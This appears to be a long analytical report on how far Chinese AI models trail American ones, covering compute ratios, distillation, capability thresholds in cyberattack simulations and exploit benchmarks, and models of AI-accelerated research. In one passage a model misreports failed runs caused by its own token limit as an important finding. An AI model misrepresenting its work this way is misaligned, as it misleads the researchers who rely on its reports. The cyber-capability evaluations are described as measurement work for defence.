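| 30× | 10 months | 6.3 | 2.5× |

An analyst who believes that methods improve sixfold a year, and so uses the last row, needs a much smaller contribution from distillation than one who uses the first row.

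The institute's own figures show how imprecise the conversion is. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published three months before the November readings, put the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months. A tenfold ratio would then be worth 15 months, which implies a divisor of 6.3-fold a year. The other estimate used about 13-fold a year, at which a tenfold ratio is worth 11 months.

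Individual training runs offer a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, released three months earlier. That ratio is also 16. Kimi K2 Thinking benefited from three more months of progress in methods, which at threefold a year reduces the ratio to about 12. At 9 to 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-5 should have scored 10 to 14 points higher, but the gap was only 4.4. Kimi K2 Thinking therefore did as well as the conversion predicts for a model with four to five and a half times its compute. GPT-5's compute is very uncertain, so the close agreement with the fourfold gain is partly luck.

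If Chinese training compute had kept growing more slowly than everyone else's, at the rates Epoch AI measured up to January 2025, the compute ratio would have more than doubled by autumn 2026. Under the same conversion, the lag would have grown by about four months. None of the series above rose that much. Either the compute ratio grew much less than those rates suggest, or Chinese developers gained more from other sources as it grew.

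### Chips from abroad

Perhaps Chinese developers have more compute than outsiders think. Fist and colleagues estimate that restrictions by America and its allies on chipmaking equipment have given America a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. China narrows the gap by buying the chips that America allows Nvidia to sell, smuggling others, obtaining chips from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea through intermediaries, and renting chips in foreign data centers.

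80,000 Hours describes renting as the largest channel. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

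These channels explain why the ratio is 16 and not 50, but the 16 already includes rented compute. To account for the fourfold gain with chips alone, Chinese developers would need four times as much compute as the institute estimates. An undercount that large seems unlikely, though a smaller one is quite possible because sales of smuggled chips go unreported. If Chinese developers had one and a half times the estimated compute, the ratio would be about 11, the implied lag 11 months and the unexplained gain 2.7-fold.

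80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, the compute ratio would triple from 16 to 48, and the implied lag would increase from 13 months to 18, assuming 13-fold yearly growth. This is consistent with the lower estimate of America's production advantage, which converts to a little over 18 months.

Concentration doesn't seem to explain the short lag either. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast a short lag partly because a Chinese national project could pool chips that American companies divide among themselves. So far, China's chips are also divided, between giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups, and several of the strongest Chinese models have come from the startups. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute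 in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. If the institute's ratio of 16 compares national groups of companies, the ratio between the leading company in each country may well be higher, which would make the short lag harder to explain.

### Inventing methods and copying them

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho, looks at three ways a developer with little compute might use it more efficiently: inventing better methods, copying methods from rivals with more compute, or training on the outputs of those rivals' models. Ho asks whether each one helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot, because equal gains would leave the compute ratio between them unchanged.

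Chinese companies have invented useful methods. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. In testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Kyle Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to DeepSeek Sparse Attention and a hybrid design from Moonshot, which both reduce the computation a model does on long texts. A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to look for savings like these.

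Ho nevertheless doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Some methods save more compute at larger scales, and richer companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. When DeepSeek publishes a method, American companies can use it too, so the method does little to narrow the gap even if it saves a lot of compute.

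Copying can be fast. A small academic team, working from only a rough description, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. The team's version scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for the original. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks. A company that copies a method immediately still has to train a new model, which takes perhaps three months. Richer companies also copy from poorer ones.

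The 13-month estimate already seems to assume copying, so copying can't account for the fourfold gain. Using growth of 13-fold a year to convert the compute ratio into a lag makes sense only if the follower has the leader's current methods. If methods took seven months to arrive, as in the AlphaFold case, the implied lag at fifteenfold growth would rise from about 12 months to 15. A realistic delay in copying therefore makes the short measured lag harder to explain.

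ChinaTalk describes another advantage of being behind, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. American companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and training tasks, which sellers often discount heavily months later. A follower that waits can buy them for perhaps a tenth of the price and spend the savings on compute. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but ChinaTalk considers it a reason to think that China gains more than 6.5 months from following America.

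### Training on rivals' outputs

The remaining factor is distillation. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic had accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million of them.

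Distillation saves compute because the follower buys a stronger model's finished solutions and trains its own model to imitate them, skipping most of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says developers can use such outputs in several stages of training.

The best public evidence of distillation's effect comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on R1's outputs. Ho compares their scores with R1's on AIME, MATH and GPQA. Model sizes are in billions of active parameters.

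| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Hindustan Times reports a separate result in which the same number of examples raised a small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. If the 180 million messages were also 10,000 tokens each, they would total nearly 2 trillion tokens, hundreds of times what DeepSeek used.

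How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Ho distrusts savings that vary this much, so he looks for evidence across broader sets of skills. Olmo 3, an openly released model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho guesses from this evidence, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

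A several-fold gain is about the size that needs explaining, but the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The Institute for Progress and Ho both rely on the experiments with R1, so their estimates share much of their evidence. Saif Khan, who estimates in Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, co-wrote the institute's August report. All these estimates rest largely on judgements about how far results on small models and school maths extend to frontier models doing real work.

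The table also suggests that distillation can't fully replace chips. A distilled model nearly as large as R1 came within 10 points of it on every test, whereas one 25 times smaller scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. Fist and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing policy, that the smaller a Chinese model is compared with its American teacher, the less it learns. The 6.5 months recovered therefore depends on the compute ratio. If the ratio grew to 50, Chinese developers would have to train relatively smaller models and would probably recover less.

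Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. Ho gives a technical reason for caution, which is that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason across many kinds of task, so a follower that relies on distillation still has to build the systems for that training.

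### What Chinese developers say

Some of the most pessimistic statements about the lag come from China. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with America may be widening. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not learn to originate as well as imitate. The same companies can be optimistic when they launch a product, as DeepSeek was when it claimed that V4 Pro was near parity.

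ByteDance is the most informative case. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake anyone, but he acknowledged that the policy was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so its difficulties suggest that distillation has helped its rivals a good deal. However, LatePost paraphrased the remarks, and The Information reported that Zhang's aim was to avoid trouble with the White House.

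The Chinese government denies extracting capabilities from American models, and several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American complaints as politics. The technique is indeed ordinary, as OpenAI's mini models show, but the American companies object that rivals broke their terms of service.

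Outsiders can't settle the argument by inspecting the models. Chinese models write measurably like American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but the internet now contains so much text from American models that a Chinese model could pick up these habits without its developer deliberately collecting their outputs. Ho also mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The message counts are stronger evidence, although they come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw such collection and tighten chip controls.

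A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that chips and good training data were both scarce, so some teams distilled from Claude "just to be fast". On this account, distillation is partly a result of the compute ratio, and a conversion that treats the two as separate would leave out this effect.

### Flattering tests and hidden models

The 6.5-month lag could also be too short. Benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models, and Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models are weak on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. V4 Pro fits this pattern. CAISI found it eight months behind on private questions, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested near parity. American developers also train towards benchmarks, so the correction should reflect only the difference in how much benchmarks overstate each side's models.

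Comparing release dates probably also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason. That is one writer's personal estimate, but the six-week delay with Mythos Preview is close to it.

These corrections shrink the gain that needs explaining. The table uses the institute's 16-fold ratio and 13-fold yearly growth.

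| Lag | Basis | Gain left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Public benchmarks and release dates | 4.0× |
| 8 months | CAISI's private tests | 2.9× |
| 8.5 months | Public benchmarks plus two hidden months | 2.6× |
| 10 months | Private tests plus two hidden months | 1.9× |

With both corrections, compute implies a lag of 13 months, and the measured lag is 10. Either a twofold gain from distillation or a moderate undercount of Chinese chips would be enough to explain the difference. The last row relies on one model and one author's guess, so it is more a lower bound on the difference than a best estimate. Under most reasonable choices, the gain needed is two- to fourfold.

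### Cutting off the supply

The American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. These defenses could show how much distillation helps. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% cut in the data distillers collect. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%.

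Both defences have gaps. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude and sometimes sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. In programming, customers can still see a model's edits and test runs, and can check whether the code works. MiniMax directed about 13 million of its exchanges at this kind of work.

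Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes the new defences hold. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and Chinese developers lose all of it, the lag should eventually approach 13 months. But a backward-looking lag can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stops improving, so the full effect would take more than half a year to appear. Models now in training also use data that their developers collected before the change.

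The result will be hard to interpret because America tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time. Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Losing all American chips would lengthen the implied lag by about five months, nearly as much as losing distillation. If Chinese models are nine or ten months behind in mid-2027, the lag alone won't show which of the two restrictions caused it.

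## Tests in which a small margin crosses a threshold

The gaps and lags measured so far are averages over many questions, so a follower six months behind usually looks only a little worse than the leader. Averages are of little use for tasks that either succeed or fail. A program has to run, a mathematical proof has to be valid, and an operation with many stages has to reach the last one. If such a task requires more skill than the follower's model has, but no more than the leader's, only the leader can do it, even though their average scores are close.

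### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single failed step ends the attempt. If a model succeeds at each step with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of finishing is p^32. Raising p from 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%.

| Success per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | under 0.01% |
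| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

When failures are rare, the chance of finishing a task is close to e^(−n × f), where n is the number of steps, f is the failure rate per step, and n × f is the expected number of failures. Most of the change in that chance happens as the expected number of failures falls from about 3 to 0.5. For a 32-step task, this means that cutting the failure rate from roughly 10% to 1.5% takes a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

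Raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 98% multiplies the odds of success at that step by 2.6. In the MIT regression, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. At that slope, going from 95% to 98% takes about 16 times the compute. The slope comes from a test of knowledge, so it is only a rough guide to tasks with many steps.

The assumption that steps are independent and equally hard is also doubtful. One very hard step can stop nearly every attempt, however reliable the model is on the others. But a failed step need not end the attempt if the model can detect and correct its mistakes.

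### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a test with this structure. In a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute received later, finished six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished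 three. The best result went from no completions to a majority in a few months.

The average number of steps provides a check on the simple formula. If every step had the same success rate and the first failure ended the attempt, each average would imply a success rate per step, and that rate would imply a completion rate. The table compares the implied completion rates with the actual results, including those of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and of the most capable American models in July 2026.

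| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied completion rate | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The formula predicts too many completions in every row. The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others, which makes the threshold sharper than the formula implies. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble carrying out a long plan. Running out of tokens can also end an attempt.

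Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The improvement from three to six could therefore be luck, but the improvement from none to six almost certainly isn't.

The test is also easier than a real attack. The network has no defenders, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. Epoch AI notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without leading to a catastrophe. Finishing the simulation may therefore not be the threshold that matters in the real world.

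### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. If abilities generally arrived this way, a leader with a modest compute advantage could have abilities that its follower lacked completely.

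Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth rise. Even the small models scored above chance under the original rule once the team added more test questions. By choosing a harsh enough scoring rule, the team also made simple image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

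This happens because the arithmetic of the 32 steps also applies to tokens. If a model's loss on each token of a five-token answer falls from 0.5 nats to 0.25, its chance of producing the exact answer rises from 8% to 29%. The loss has fallen steadily, but the score on a test that requires all five tokens has more than tripled.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual improvement, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors cannot compound. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) supports them on this point. It describes tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring.

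A real jump can also be predictable. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of this training, they could in some cases forecast whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. That range covers a threefold compute ratio, so a follower could sometimes predict which abilities it would gain by catching up.

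The two sides of the dispute are compatible. All-or-nothing scoring creates most of the sudden jumps, so a forecaster who wants to see progress coming should use graded scores. But some tasks are all-or-nothing in practice, and for those, all-or-nothing scoring describes what a user gets. For example, half a proof may give a mathematician a useful start, but it doesn't establish the theorem.

Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show how far a graded score and a count of complete successes can differ on the same test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a graded score of 32%, a bit under half the 76.2% that The Decoder reports as the average for the leading American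 models. A complete success means running code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

### How long a leader stays alone above a threshold

A leader that crosses a threshold first is the only one past it until the follower crosses too. That period is the backward-looking lag, and its length doesn't depend on how valuable the threshold is. The follower can usually soon do whatever the leader could do when it first crossed.

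UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, based on short tasks and longer simulations. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks that each test a narrow skill. On the longer simulations it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones", one of the simulations, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out.

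Compounding errors would explain the longer lag on long tasks, but UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also tested the open-weight models without tuning its setup for them, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Later estimates are near the top of the institute's range. In Epoch AI's newsletter in October 2026, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He attributed the figure to the joint British and American assessment, but that assessment gives no lag in months.

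The exclusive period was shorter on "The Last Ones". Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 finished the simulation in one of ten attempts. The period was a little under five months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview. By 16 July, four closed models had finished the simulation, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

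Whether a 10% success rate is enough depends on the consequences of failure. If a model can retry freely, a 10% success rate gives it a 90% chance of at least one success within 22 attempts. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs three. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. In that case, the leader's advantage is running costs about seven times lower. But if a failed attempt alerts the target or uses up the only opportunity, the two models' chances of success are 10% and 60%, and the leader's advantage is large.

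The consequences of reaching a threshold can also depend on who reaches it first. Developers of closed models can monitor and block users, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests.

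The lead may have grown since the summer, because in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 100% on ExploitBench. If the claim is accurate, the July average for American models is out of date, and ExploitBench can no longer measure how far ahead the leader is.

### Work that has to be good enough to use

Cyberattacks are unusual because success is so clearly defined. Most jobs have less exact standards, but employers still won't accept work below a certain quality. Epoch AI tested whether leading models had reached that quality by giving them 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and grading the results against the standards it applies to its staff.

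*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who relied on that report would have reached a false conclusion, which is worse than having no report.

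The 65% also does not measure distance to the threshold, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because models may have met the easier standards first. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of the standard for the jobs in Epoch AI's November test. Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 is eight points above Fable 5.1's in October. At 9 to 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a threefold ratio is worth only four to six points, so the leading model fell short even after a larger gain than that ratio would provide.

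One task had crossed the threshold before the October test. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. So ordinary work does have thresholds, but tasks reach them at different times, and the total amount of work a company can hand over grows gradually.

Freelance work shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index is the percentage of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI system's work at least as good as a paid professional's, so each project either passes or fails. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Improved software around the newer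 models accounts for some of the rise. Fable 5 passes on nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but both still fail on more than four fifths of them.

### When three times the compute could decide an outcome

Combining the 32-step formula with the MIT slope gives an estimate of the effect of a threefold compute ratio near a threshold. Three times the compute multiplies the odds of success at each step by about 1.46, and ten times multiplies them by 2.2.

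| Follower's success per step | Follower finishes | Leader finishes with 3× compute | Leader finishes with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 95% | 19% | 32% | 47% |
| 98% | 52% | 64% | 74% |
| 99% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

The leader's advantage from threefold compute peaks at about 14 points, when the follower finishes about a third of its attempts. Adding more steps doesn't increase that peak, but both sides need to be more reliable to reach it. On these assumptions, a threefold ratio improves the leader's odds but does not by itself separate a side that fails from one that succeeds.

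The history of "The Last Ones" suggests a much larger effect. If the leader and follower share methods and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a threefold compute ratio converts to a lead of about five months. That is roughly the time between the release of Opus 4.6 in February and the July assessment. Opus 4.6 never finished the simulation, but by July the best models finished six or seven attempts out of ten. A follower five months behind in July would have failed at a simulation the leader could usually finish.

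The two estimates differ because the slope measures only the effect of compute on a knowledge test, while the five months include every improvement that developers made, such as more reinforcement learning on long tasks. Progress was also unusually fast in that period. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded that trend. The institute could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The effect seems most likely to lie between the two estimates, closer to the larger one in fields where capability is rising quickly.

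A threefold compute ratio could therefore decide an outcome when the task is at the edge of the leader's ability, neither side can easily retry, and the result stays settled after the follower catches up. Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software nearly meets these conditions for a defender. If the leader's model finds a flaw and the owner repairs it in those five months, the follower's model can't exploit it.

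The ratio matters much less when the follower can wait. If compute grows fivefold a year and the follower gets new methods as late as it reaches new capabilities, a threefold lead lasts about eight months. A company choosing a tool for routine work loses little by adopting it eight months later. The ratio also doesn't affect whether either model passes when both are well short of the standard, as in Epoch AI's tests, or comfortably above it. A threefold advantage in inference compute alone matters less than the same advantage in training compute.

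## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

A leader with three times its follower's compute might reach a capability threshold about five months before the follower. That estimate assumes both improve at a similar pace, which is reasonable as long as more compute only leads to better models. But developers now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and choose between research ideas, so more compute also speeds up research. If this *research feedback loop* is strong enough, the leader's progress accelerates first, and past growth rates no longer show how much progress a month of lead represents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could become durable this way.

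### A model with three outcomes

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the same 1995 model of innovation that Whitfill and colleagues used for their time-horizon forecast, and add AI capability as an input to research. A simplified version is

dA/dt = θ × (K × Q)^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
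- K is the compute spent on research.
- Q is AI capability, counted as the useful research that a unit of compute yields. K × Q is therefore the total research input.
- λ sets how much extra research input helps. It is below 1 if many researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts.
- β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Better methods make AI systems better researchers, so let Q = A^ψ, where ψ sets the size of that effect. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives

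growth rate of A = θ × K^λ × A^(λψ − β).

Each improvement in methods makes AI researchers more productive, which λψ in the exponent represents, but also uses up one of the easier ideas, which β represents. The ratio λψ/β is the strength of the loop. With compute fixed, progress slows when the ratio is below 1, stays steady when it equals 1, and keeps accelerating when it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

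Suppose two developers have the same fixed amount of compute, methods have been improving threefold a year, and the leader is six months ahead when AI takes over its research. The follower reaches the same point six months later and then retraces the leader's path. The table shows how the gap changes in each case, measured in months of progress at the old pace, with λ and β set to 1.

| Strength of the loop | Gap at the start | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 18 months |
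|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months |

The follower is six calendar months behind in every cell, so release dates alone would not distinguish these cases. In the bottom row, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 22 months, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

A compute ratio adds to these gaps because the leader's research also runs faster. If both sides' methods are equally good, a leader with ten times the research compute improves its methods 10^λ times as fast, or about four times as fast if λ is 0.6. The old conversion still holds in one case. If the loop's strength is below 1, both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and each side develops its own methods, progress settles at a steady rate and a tenfold ratio still gives a 17-month lead. The loop changes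 only how much progress those months contain. With λ and β at 1, a tenfold compute ratio becomes a hundredfold gap in effective compute without the loop and a thousandfold gap with a loop of strength 0.5.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its overall progress becomes four times as fast. After six months at the new pace, its lead equals 24 months of progress at the old pace, or about 28 points on the ECI instead of 7. If the follower speeds up in the same way six months after the leader did, it stays six months behind. If it never speeds up, then a year after the leader's acceleration it is 42 months of old-pace progress behind. Its backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is only ten and a half months at that point.

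Making research on methods four times as fast speeds up overall progress by less than four times if compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods go from improving effective compute threefold a year to 81-fold, effective compute grows 405-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale that is 2.2 times the old pace, so a six-month lead equals about 13 months of progress at the old pace.

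### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The model above multiplies compute by AI capability, so better AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. Many economists and AI researchers doubt this, because somebody has to test new ideas and the tests need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They combine research compute K and labour L in the formula

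research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a company can keep speeding up research by adding labour alone. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping because there is too little compute for it to use. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

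Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more of it per employee, and the size of that shift gives an estimate of 2.58. A second version of the model replaces raw compute with near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown so much that the cost of each experiment has risen faster than salaries, and the estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

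The two differ greatly. The table gives the effect of a thousandfold increase in research labour when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | about 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments) | none |

The AI Futures Project estimates that a workforce 1,000 times as large would speed up progress only 25-fold, which is close to the second row. If the same pattern held for smaller workforces, a fourfold speed-up would take a workforce about 20 times as large.

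Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, and for lack of data Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is a serious problem for the second version. Epoch AI's later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs suggests that the assumed ratio is also far off. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right.

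The condition for a runaway loop, in which progress accelerates without limit, depends on σ. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If σ is above 1, a runaway loop occurs when λ/β, the *return to research*, is above 1. If σ equals 1, the return must be above 1/(1 − γ). If σ is below 1, a runaway loop occurs only if ideas get easier to find over time, and in that case human researchers alone would already have started one.

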